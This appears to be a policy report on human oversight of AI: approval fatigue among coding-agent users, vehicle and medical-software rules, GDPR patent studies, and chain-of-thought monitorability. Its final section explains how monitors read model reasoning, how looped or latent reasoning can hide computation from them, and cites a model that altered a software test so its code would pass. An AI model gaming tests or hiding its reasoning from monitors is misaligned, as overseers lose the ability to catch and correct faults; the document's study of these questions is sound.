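When the system is an agent, the reviewer has to check many actions instead of a single output. Suppose a coding agent takes 600 actions in an eight-hour job and must ask before each one. If a developer needs 20 seconds to check a request, she spends 200 minutes on approvals. If she is busy with other work and answers after five minutes on average, the agent waits 50 hours, and a job that could have run overnight takes more than two days. If it asks only before 12 risky actions, it waits one hour and she spends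 four minutes checking.

Developers under this kind of pressure seem to save time by looking less closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They asked about reviewing the code an agent writes and about approving the actions it takes along the way, such as running a command or reading a file of passwords. An action can delete data or expose a secret without leaving a trace in the finished code.

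Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who had not (70% versus 43%), and the gap remained after adjusting for how long and how often they had used agents. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems approved most types of action without close review more often than the rest did.

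Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they did not compensate with other safeguards. Most developers (69%) agreed that line-by-line code review could not keep up with what agents produce, and only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Most said that agents had reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of the listed supervision tasks very or extremely demanding.

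These are self-reports from volunteers, and they do not establish that the unreviewed approvals did any damage. Many commands are harmless, and a developer who approves them quickly may be using her attention well. But the answers undermine the idea that a request for approval guarantees that someone has thought about the command, even though each of these developers formally counts as a human in the loop.

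Many users seem to be moving from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users let the agent approve its own actions more often but also interrupted it more often. In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. They most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or taken a wrong direction (65%). Only 34% reported stepping in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People may therefore be better at keeping an agent on task than at guarding against rare dangerous actions.

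An agent's autonomy also depended more on the developer than on the kind of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, differences between activities explained 2.1%, and the rest was unexplained. Under Article 14, oversight should match the risk and the context, so a provider who relies on users to set the right level of oversight may get very different levels for the same task.

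More than half of the developers who answered said they would grant agents more autonomy if they could limit, observe or reverse the agents' actions. A legal duty to approve every action would make long jobs much slower, and on this evidence developers would often approve actions without scrutinizing them. Limits on an agent's access and a reliable way to undo its changes also cost money to build, but they do not depend on a developer still paying attention after hundreds of requests.

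## Have human-control rules changed what gets built? Vehicles, medical software and patents

Carmakers worked under rules about human control long before AI agents existed, and the vehicles they put on the road are publicly known. American medical software is a second test case, because some of it is exempt from regulation only if a clinician can review the basis of its advice. Economists have also used patents to study whether the GDPR changed the direction of AI research.

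### Steering wheels that nobody uses

A driver-assistance system steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person must watch the road throughout and correct its mistakes, so it has a human on the loop. A conditional system lets the person look away but may prompt them to take over. A driverless system handles the whole trip within set limits, such as certain streets, and doesn't need anyone on board who can drive.

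US federal safety standards require equipment that only a driver would use. The brake standard requires a foot pedal, which Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* calls an unworkable barrier for vehicles without manual controls. Federal rules also limit a car's stopping distance. Because the pedal rule is a design standard and the distance limit is a performance standard, a regulator can drop the first and keep the second. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed this in June 2026 for vehicles that only a computer will drive, as NHTSA's *FMVSS updates brake pedal requirements* explains. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) would also let these vehicles omit a gear display.

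None of this was final on 3 December 2026. The agency had proposed changes to six standards, and its head hoped to issue final rules soon, according to *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The agency is also developing its first standard for how well an automated system drives, and has run pilot tests at simulated junctions.

Most companies avoided the problem by keeping the steering wheel. Waymo, the market leader, fits sensors and computers to electric cars whose ordinary controls satisfy the standards. General Motors asked NHTSA in 2022 to exempt the Origin, a shuttle with no steering wheel, but the agency never decided. GM abandoned the Origin in July 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty and the cost of each vehicle. A quick exemption might not have saved it, since GM's subsidiary Cruise had also lost its California permits by then.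 One of Cruise's cars, which had a steering wheel, had dragged a pedestrian along a street.

Amazon's Zoox, another shuttle without a steering wheel, got further. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that NHTSA cleared Zoox on 30 July 2026 to charge for rides, with at most 2,500 vehicles over two years. Amazon hopes eventually to build up to 10,000 a year, or 20,000 over two years. At that rate, the cap would exclude seven vehicles in eight and raise the cost of each remaining one, because development costs would be spread over fewer vehicles. A hypothetical $500 million development cost would come to $200,000 per vehicle over 2,500 vehicles, but $25,000 over 20,000.

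Tesla certified up to 1,000 Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, without first asking the regulator, NHTSA (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. The inquiry covers, among other things, how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable (NHTSA, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*). Tesla had until 30 October to answer. 凤凰网 reported no known progress since then, and Tesla had meanwhile extended the service to Dallas and planned to start in Miami on 10 December.

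The standards delayed cars without steering wheels and still limit how many Zoox can run, but they have not kept such cars off the road. They affected the body of the car more than the AI that drives it, since the same software can work with or without a wheel. For a company like Waymo, the standards add a cost, probably a small one compared with the price of the sensors. It is too early to look for lock-in. Even if Waymo keeps the wheel after the rules change, it may do so to let staff move a stranded car by hand.

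### Supervised driving in Europe

European rules reach further into what the software may do. Three of them treat the person in the car very differently.

| Regulation | Systems covered | Role of the person | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024 | Driver assistance | Watches the road at all times | The system must check that the driver is paying attention |
| UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021 | Conditional automation on motorways | Takes over on request | Top speed of 60 km/h at first, 130 km/h since 2023 |
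| EU Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted in 2022 | Driverless vehicles | None on board | 1,500 vehicles of each type a year |

An older UN steering rule, Regulation 79, led Tesla to cut back its Autopilot software in Europe in 2019. The European version steered less sharply in bends and cancelled any lane change it could not begin within five seconds of signalling. The rule did not apply in the United States, where owners kept the fuller version.

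The speed limit in Regulation 157 had a similar effect. Mercedes won German approval for its conditional system, Drive Pilot, in 2021, but drivers could use it only in slow motorway traffic. After the UN raised the limit, Mercedes developed a version for speeds up to 95 km/h. In early 2026, it left Drive Pilot out of the renewed S-Class because few customers wanted the system and it was expensive to make. The speed limit doesn't explain that decision, because by then the regulation allowed higher speeds than Mercedes had offered.

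It is doubtful whether supervision makes such systems safer. NHTSA's review of Autopilot, which closed in April 2024, found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of the system apparently played a part. Many drivers had stopped paying attention. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona while its safety operator, whose job was to watch the road, was looking at her phone. Regulation 171 is meant to reduce such inattention by requiring the car to monitor the driver. This is better than a warning in a manual, but it doesn't help when a driver is looking at the road and thinking about something else.

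### Driverless trucks in California and Texas

California provides a cleaner test, because for years it let companies run driverless cars but not driverless trucks. Its rules excluded autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds until 28 April 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Waymo's taxis were common in San Francisco and Los Angeles, while FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* described autonomous trucks as almost absent from the state.

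Companies tested driverless trucks outside California. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) reports that Aurora, a company with roots in Silicon Valley, had been testing its trucks in Texas since 2025. According to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, California had lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona, even though several of the companies are based in California. Some of the testing might have gone to Texas under any rules, because it has long, straight freight routes and little snow. But driverless trucks were absent from California's own motorways, while driverless cars were common in its cities, because the state's rule excluded the trucks.

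It did not cause lock-in, because the companies kept gaining experience in other states. Driverless trucks seem to be following the same course as one of the designs in the worked example with two hospital tools. That design won customers abroad and was ready to return as soon as the home market opened.

The new rules instead make development more expensive. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) opened the state to testing and deployment of heavy autonomous vehicles. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to operate commercially. Trucking Dive reports that heavy trucks must complete 500,000 miles in each of the two test phases, ten times the figure for light vehicles. If each truck covers 100,000 miles a year, a large company running 20 trucks could finish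 the full million miles in six months, but a start-up with two would need five years.

A permanent safety operator would cost far more. American law lets a truck driver drive for at most 11 hours before a long rest. At 60 miles an hour that is 660 miles, while a driverless truck that stops for two hours a day for fuel and checks could cover 1,320. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill requiring an operator in every heavy autonomous truck, but the governor vetoed it. Under California's current rules, a company starts with a human operator and can remove the operator after producing the required evidence. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has no provision for removing human oversight in this way.

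The law is only one reason people sit in these trucks. Soon after Aurora began driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025, the manufacturer of its trucks asked it to put an observer back in the driver's seat. Aurora considered this unnecessary but agreed.

### How safe driverless cars have been

How much is lost by keeping a person at the wheel depends on how well the car drives without one. Waymo reports that, over 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with a serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and about 80% fewer with any injury. A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covering the first 56.7 million miles, put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at 85%, with a range of 39% to 99%.

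In one of Waymo's earlier comparisons, human drivers had about 2.8 injury crashes per million miles. If driverless cars have 80% fewer, a rule meant to protect people leads to about 224 more injury crashes (280 instead of 56) when it keeps humans driving for 100 million miles.

Several things limit the estimate. Waymo chose where and when its cars drove, and its own staff made the comparison, although independent researchers can check much of the crash data. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so even 127 million miles are too few to conclude much about fatal crashes. The cars also make mistakes that few people would. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children off. The record also covers only Waymo's taxis, so it isn't evidence about Tesla's, and even less about a 36-tonne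 truck at motorway speed.

The figures are also much more relevant to some rules than to others. Waymo's record comes from cars with steering wheels, so the federal equipment standards caused few of those 224 crashes. A law requiring a safety driver in every taxi would cause many more of them, because it would eliminate the main cost saving and therefore most of the service.

### A legal advantage for advice that doctors can check

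In medicine, American law rewards readable advice directly. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Software outside the definition needs no review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, it must meet four criteria:

- it does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns;
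- it works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline;
- it supports a health professional's decisions;
- it enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, in the words that Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) gives, and not to rely primarily on them.

A program that recommends an antibiotic and lists the allergy, kidney function and guideline behind its choice can probably be sold without FDA review, because a doctor can check each of them. If a neural network makes the same recommendation but shows only the drug's name, the manufacturer needs FDA authorisation. This makes the opaque program more expensive to bring to market, but doesn't ban it.

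The FDA issued new guidance on the criteria on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with another version, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The agency now more explicitly allows software to give a single recommendation, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) concludes that more products can now reach the market without review.

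The FDA still restricts software for urgent decisions, but now does so under the fourth criterion, because a doctor in a hurry may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency still does not define which decisions are urgent. It will also consider how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review. A hospital triage tool that advises would therefore probably count as a device, as would one that decides, so the exemption gives neither design much of an advantage in emergency care.

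An article in the National Law Review advises companies that want to stay outside device regulation to design their software around the FDA's clarifications, and to invest above all in labelling and a transparent user interface. A company could follow much of this advice by displaying a clear summary of the evidence alongside a complex model's output, so the exemption may have changed displays more than models. Exempt software appears on no public register, so nobody can count how many developers have shaped their products to fit the exemption.

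### The opaque devices the FDA has authorised

The agency does publish a list of the AI devices it has authorised, and many of them use opaque models. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* cites an analysis of the 691 devices listed by October 2023, most of them for radiology. By July 2025 the list had grown to about 1,250. In cardiology, the number of authorised AI devices rose from 5 in 2016 to 60 in 2022, according to *Deep learning for electrocardiogram interpretation*.

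These numbers show that American law does not keep opaque models out of medicine, but they are weaker evidence about the review criterion itself. Software that analyzes images fails the first criterion, as CITI Program stresses, so its maker has to go to the FDA whether or not a doctor can follow the model. Simple models also do poorly on images. A fair test would compare programs that work from patients' records, where a readable model does gain an exemption, but the data for those programs are missing.

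The FDA has also authorised autonomous systems. In 2018 it cleared IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic damage and gives a result without a specialist. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected about 87% of those with the disease and correctly gave a negative result to about 90% of those without it. London wanted this kind of test for opaque systems. The standard of evidence is generally lower. Most manufacturers of the 691 devices reported measures such as diagnostic accuracy but little about patients' long-term health.

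Most authorised imaging tools still assist a radiologist, and law is only one possible reason. A hospital that buys an autonomous tool takes on more liability, insurers may not pay for its readings, and radiologists have some say in what their departments buy.

### Reports from European medicine

The most direct testimony that regulation pushes developers towards readable designs comes from European rheumatology. In *Artificial intelligence in healthcare faces regulatory challenges*, Servy, Braithwaite and colleagues (2026) describe their own model, which recognises arthritis flare-ups from step counts recorded by a wearable tracker. In a pilot study with 174 patients, its sensitivity and specificity were above 94%. They planned an 800-patient trial in which the system would schedule appointments when it detected a flare-up.

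One team cancelled its trial. Under the EU's newer medical device rules, the trial needed almost as much paperwork as a finished product. The team reports that others have gone back to validated scores, checklists and transparent decision trees, which more easily meet current expectations about explanation. Wallace and Castro predicted this substitution in 2018.

It is hard to say how much of this the oversight and transparency duties caused. Servy and colleagues acknowledge that the project also had technical difficulties. The burden they describe in most detail, documentation and proof of performance, would also apply to a readable model if the same medical claims were made for it. The AI Act's high-risk duties had not yet begun to apply, so only the expectation of them could have affected the project. Servy and colleagues also describe a route that leads away from simple models. On their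 reading of the rules, a hospital can avoid the high-risk class by developing and running a language model for its own use. In that case the law influences who builds the system but not how readable it is.

Counts of products show no comparable shift. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) compared approvals, patents and venture funding for medical AI before and after the EU announced the Act. It found no lasting significant change except in OECD data, where the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed. But developers could move from complex tools to simple ones while the number of approvals stays steady, and announcing rules may have less effect than having them in force.

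### Patents after the GDPR

Economists who study the GDPR mostly use a method called difference in differences. They compare how patenting changed in places the law affects with how it changed elsewhere over the same years, and attribute the difference to the law. The method works only if patenting in both sets of places would have followed the same trend without the law.

Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025), in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, applied this comparison to 559,962 American AI patents from inventors in 48 countries between 2000 and 2019. After controlling for factors such as research spending and population, they found that EU countries had 10.8% fewer AI patents a year than the comparison implied. The law's estimated effect is slower growth rather than a fall in patents. For example, if patents in the other countries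 doubled from 100 to 200, those in a similar EU country would have risen from 100 to about 178.

The main weakness is that Yoon and colleagues start the effect in 2011, when the EU revived its plans for reform. The Commission had not yet published a draft, and the law did not apply until 2018. They report that the effect also holds with 2016 or 2018 as the starting year. But the boom in deep learning began in 2012, and much of it happened in large American technology companies. The two groups of countries had moved in parallel before 2011, but a boom centred in one group might have made them diverge even without the reform.

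*Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) provides more useful evidence on design because it looks at what kind of AI companies patented. It uses patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021 and compares companies by how much of their market was in the EU. Companies with more of their market there filed more patents for methods that need little data and fewer for methods that need a lot. EU-based firms accounted for most of the change. *Innovation and the GDPR*, a review of this research by Martin and von Grafenstein, puts the rise at 1.6% and the fall at 1.5%, and reports that total AI patenting by EU firms fell by 1.1%.

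So a law about data seems to have shifted AI research slightly, away from methods that need much data, such as deep learning, and toward methods that need less. This does not necessarily mean a shift toward interpretable models. The methods that need less data include rule-based systems, transfer learning, in which a developer adapts an existing model to a new task, and training on synthetic data. The last two usually produce neural networks that are as hard to follow as any other.

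| Study | Comparison | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | EU and less regulated countries, 2000–2019 | 10.8% fewer AI patents | Effect starts in 2011, before a draft existed |
| Frey and colleagues | Companies more and less exposed to the EU, 2010–2021 | Small shift towards methods that need less data | Sorts methods by data use, not by readability |
| Rydfors | Three EU countries with Canada and Israel, 2011–2021 | No significant change | Too few countries to detect a small effect |

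The last row comes from Rydfors's student thesis, *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*. The thesis covers five countries and could easily have missed a shift of 1.5%, so it does not contradict the larger study.

### Investment, and what no study has separated

Venture capital investment changed more. Martin and von Grafenstein report studies in which the number of monthly deals in EU companies fell by 22% to 25% after May 2018, relative to American trends, mainly because American investors held back. The loss would matter for design if the money would have gone to European developers of autonomous or opaque systems, but the studies do not show what the companies would have built.

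Another well-known result looks less secure. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues found that EU firms using a large cloud provider cut data storage by 26% and processing by 15% relative to comparable American firms. Martin and von Grafenstein object that the largest drop was among manufacturers, which have less reason than software companies to hold personal data. They think the American AI boom, which increased demand for cloud computing from 2018, could explain much of the gap.

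Companies complain mostly about data. In a 2024 survey by the German industry association Bitkom, 52% of companies said that the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, and about half of those said it made it harder to train models on enough data. But a study of eleven large American financial companies found that those with more European business invested more in AI, perhaps because the law had forced them to organize their data. Eleven companies are a weak basis for a general claim, but the results suggest that spending on compliance can also have useful effects.

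Martin and von Grafenstein conclude that the GDPR has on balance harmed innovation, and that nobody has systematically tested which of its mechanisms is responsible. None of these studies isolates the effect of the right to human intervention or the duty to explain automated decisions, because both came with rules on consent, data reuse and fines. American credit law is more informative because its duty to give reasons is largely separate from other rules, though lenders' choice of model is mostly hidden.

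A better study would classify patents by how readable the models are, and compare uses in which people have a right to reasons with uses in which they do not, both in the EU and elsewhere. Suppose the readable share of new patents starts at 20% in every group. In the EU it rises to 30% for credit and hiring and to 25% for warehouse software, while elsewhere it rises to 24% and 23%. The share for credit and hiring would then have risen 5 points more than the share for warehouse software in the EU, and 1 point more elsewhere. The difference of 4 points would be a fair estimate of the duties' effect. The study would not cover scoring models that companies keep as trade secrets rather than patent.

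## Should frontier models be required to reason in readable text?

Nobody can read the inner workings of a commercial language model, and the more readable networks that researchers have trained so far are weak. But today's leading models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers use that text to supervise them. In September 2026, reports that OpenAI had adopted a design that needs less written reasoning started a dispute over whether developers should be free to build such models. A rule against them would directly restrict the architecture of the most capable AI, which no oversight or transparency duty now in force does.

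### What a chain of thought reveals

Most language models are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token, data pass through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the results of the one before. If a problem needs more successive steps than the stack has layers, the model cannot solve it in one pass. It has to write down an intermediate result, which becomes part of its input for the next token, much as a person does long multiplication on paper. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) concludes that this limit forces transformers to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks.

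Developers train reasoning models by rewarding good answers. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), explains that if developers do not also grade the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of it. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, mainly to avoid pressure to supervise that text. A transparency law giving every user the right to see the reasoning might therefore make it less informative, because companies would have to clean it up for the public.

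*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by about forty researchers, describes a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or review it more closely. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, mention experiments in which a model wrote that it would "fudge" a software test, then altered the test so that its code would pass, which someone who saw only the passed test might have missed. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reading the reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone.

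Researchers can measure monitorability by changing a model's input and checking whether the reasoning mentions the change. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, did this by adding a user's correct guess at the answer. Suppose a model gets a question right in 40% of attempts without the guess and 80% with it. At least half of the correct answers given with the guess must depend on it, since (80 − 40) / 80 = 50%. If the monitor finds reasoning that acknowledges relying on the guess in 30% of all correct answers given with it, the monitorability score is 30 / 50 = 0.6. The highest possible score is 1, which means that the reasoning revealed the guess's influence at least as often as the guess must have mattered.

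A model can score below 1 without concealing anything. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes a model that settles on an answer first and then writes a plausible justification, which makes its reasoning no better than a post hoc explanation. In other cases, the extra words help the model calculate without describing the calculation. The text can also drift from ordinary language. When OpenAI published some of its agents' reasoning in a recent incident report, it added "plain-language interpretations".

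The text gives a developer a useful but partial view of a model's reasoning. It omits whatever the model can work out in a single forward pass, and better models can work out more that way. Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitorability may be fragile under new training methods and even under continued scaling.

### How recurrent depth works

Recurrent depth lets a model do more computation before it writes each word. An ordinary model with 40 layers, for example, passes data through each layer once and then writes a word. A recurrent version might pass the data through layers 1 to 10 once, then through layers 11 to 30 four times, with each pass starting from the results of the previous one. The data then go through layers 31 to 40 once, and the model writes a word. Engineers also call this design a looped transformer.

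Wang and colleagues give the formula for the number of layers the data pass through per word:

effective depth = fixed layers + (number of passes × looped layers).

Here that is 20 + (4 × 20) = 100, so the model does 100 layers of work in a row to write one word, although it has only 40 layers. The table shows the effect on a problem that needs 2,000 successive steps, assuming each layer performs one step.

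| Design | Layers of work per word | Fewest words needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 40 layers | 40 | 50 |
| 20 layers looped 4 times | 100 | 20 |
| 20 layers looped 10 times | 220 | 10 |
| 20 layers looped 99 times | 2,000 | 1 |

A monitor would still see 20 intermediate results if the model used four passes, but with 99 passes the model could reach the answer without writing any of them down. Any concern about recurrent depth therefore depends heavily on how many passes a developer uses.

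The figures are upper limits on hidden reasoning, because a model may not learn to use all its depth. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that looped models can in principle move much of a chain of thought inside the loop. But the usual training method, predicting the next word, gives no direct feedback on those internal steps, so a model may have difficulty learning them.

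Running a model's layers more than once adds depth without adding parameters, so a looped model takes up less memory than an ordinary one of the same depth. Ouro-2.6B, a small looped model from ByteDance, runs its 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026) cites Google research in which looped models nearly matched ordinary models of the same effective depth on many reasoning tasks. It also describes a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that performed like one with 50 billion.

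The saving in computing power is less certain. In the example, the recurrent model does 2.5 times as much computation per word, so it saves computation only if it writes fewer than 40% as many words. That is plausible, because a word carries much less information than the internal numbers a recurrent model can pass on. Davies and Bearman think removing this limit on information could make models significantly more efficient and capable, which gives companies a commercial reason to try.

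### Is hidden reasoning harder to monitor?

Some experimental designs go further than recurrent depth and replace the written steps with internal states, an approach called latent reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, August 2026) compares latent reasoning with written reasoning in versions of one small language model with about a billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of questions each version answered correctly.

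| How the model reasons | Maths problems | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 25.5 | 68.3 |
| Writes its reasoning | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| Latent, weakly supervised | 55.5 | 66.4 |
| Latent, each step supervised | 56.1 | 64.4 |

On maths, written reasoning was about six points more accurate than latent reasoning, though latent reasoning took fewer steps. On everyday questions, written reasoning was the least accurate of the four methods. At this scale, requiring models to reason in text would not have reduced accuracy on the problems where reasoning helped.

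Ferreira and colleagues then trained each version to rely on hints, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably 1,020. They tested whether various monitors could detect when a hint had changed the answer. When the maths was written out, a monitor could often detect that the calculation did not lead to the answer given. A hint's influence was harder to detect on everyday questions, because several lines of reasoning can support the same answer.

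The most consistent monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it produces the answer. It worked well with both written and latent reasoning. Translating latent states into text also helped on maths, but not on everyday questions. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model wrote out its reasoning.

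Wang and colleagues reached a compatible result for recurrent depth. They compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor. However, the models differed in their training data, and the few publicly available looped models are small. Neither study can establish how a frontier model would behave.

The probe's success also gives only limited support for letting written reasoning disappear. Ferreira and colleagues trained it on examples in which they already knew whether the model had relied on a hint. A company has no such examples of misbehaviour that nobody has anticipated, but a person or another model can read a chain of thought and notice something unexpected. Outside auditors can read text without access to the model's internals, which companies guard closely.

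### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. According to Kahn (2026), *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, OpenAI had used recurrent depth for part of the architecture. Pachocki and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning readable.

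The public record on the architecture is incomplete. Pachocki promised more details later, and Davies and Bearman wrote in November that OpenAI had still not categorically confirmed the design. 凤凰网 reported Pachocki as saying that computation in OpenAI's most advanced models, including Astra, was at most about twice as deep as in GPT-4. The 100-layer example, at 2.5 times the depth of the original, would exceed that ratio. In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but denied having intended this.

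OpenAI confirmed that monitoring had become harder. Astra's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The card also said that, for most output lengths, monitorability was significantly lower than in the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so shorter answers and reasoning probably do not explain the whole decline. Davies and Bearman add that, according to the card, Astra can do many more tasks without any chain of thought.

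OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If the system that raised those flags relied on the models' written reasoning, some of the improvement could be because Astra's reasoning revealed less. But a model that misbehaves less may be safer overall even if it is harder to monitor, so monitorability alone is not a measure of safety.

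Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and he gave several in his essay three days after the release. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, has also made them much more capable when they write nothing down.

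Others support part of this account. In 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, argues that stronger models need less written reasoning because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. Within the GPT-5.6 family, Luna used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded that Sol was less interpretable. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind also found its latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, "more challenging" to monitor than earlier ones, though still legible, and that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. A problem at three companies is unlikely to come from one company's architecture, but outsiders cannot rule out that all three have changed their designs in similar ways.

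Several safety experts doubted that architecture could be left to the companies. Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI had apparently crossed one of the industry's few red lines if the report was true. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that the choice was "potentially reckless". He noted that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

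Kahn reports that some experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo likewise told Pachocki that OpenAI's own restraint was not the only issue. This concern applies whether or not looping caused Astra's decline. In the table above, going from 4 passes to 99 requires no new invention, only more looping and a way to train the model to use it.

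### Voluntary norms and the incentive to abandon them

The 2025 position paper proposed the mildest policy, which leaves developers free to use any architecture. It asked them to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results and weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding what to train or release, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Pachocki signed the paper. Developers can adopt such norms quickly and change them easily as research advances, which matters while scientists still disagree about the effects of looping.

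Competition could make norms of readable reasoning unstable. Suppose two developers each earn 10 if both keep their models' reasoning readable. If one switches to a cheaper, less readable design, it earns 12 and its rival earns 7. If both switch, neither gains an advantage, both lose a way to catch faults, and each earns 9. Each developer earns more by switching, whether its rival switches (9 rather than 7) or not (12 rather than 10). Both therefore switch and earn less than if neither had.

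Delaney and colleagues use the term "monitorability tax" for what developers give up to keep models readable, relative to the benefit to society, and argue that the right policy depends on its size. If readable models are also the best and cheapest, companies will build them without a rule. Results from the small models in the August comparison suggest that the tax is low for maths. Commercial interest in looping suggests that it may be higher for frontier models, but nobody has published a measurement for those.

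### Disclosure of indicators

Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly publish five indicators, chosen from 21 candidates:

- whether qualified outsiders can examine the raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture;
- how easily a person can follow the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4;
- how well the reasoning matches what the model actually computes;
- what share of harmful behaviour the monitoring system misses;
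- how much better a monitor performs with the reasoning than with actions alone.

Comparing how well a monitor works with and without a model's reasoning could show that readable reasoning is no longer worth protecting. If a monitor catches 60% of harmful actions without the reasoning and 85% with it, the reasoning adds 25 points. If better monitoring of actions later raises the first figure to 84% and the second stays at 85%, the reasoning adds only one point, and a developer would have little reason to avoid a more efficient design that doesn't reason in readable text.

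No leading developer reports all five indicators, but each has been reported by at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the proposal looks feasible. The main objection is that leaked reasoning could help competitors train their own models and may contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman would therefore restrict access to vetted evaluators, governments and accredited researchers. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has already examined raw chains of thought from several companies under agreed terms.

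Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) focuses on architecture and favours reporting "opaque serial depth", a measure that Google DeepMind researchers introduced. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes it as the longest path through a model's computation that passes through no readable bottleneck, such as a written word. If each layer counts as one step, the depth is 40 for the ordinary model above and 100 for the recurrent one. An outside organisation could verify a company's figure by interviewing employees, without seeing the design.

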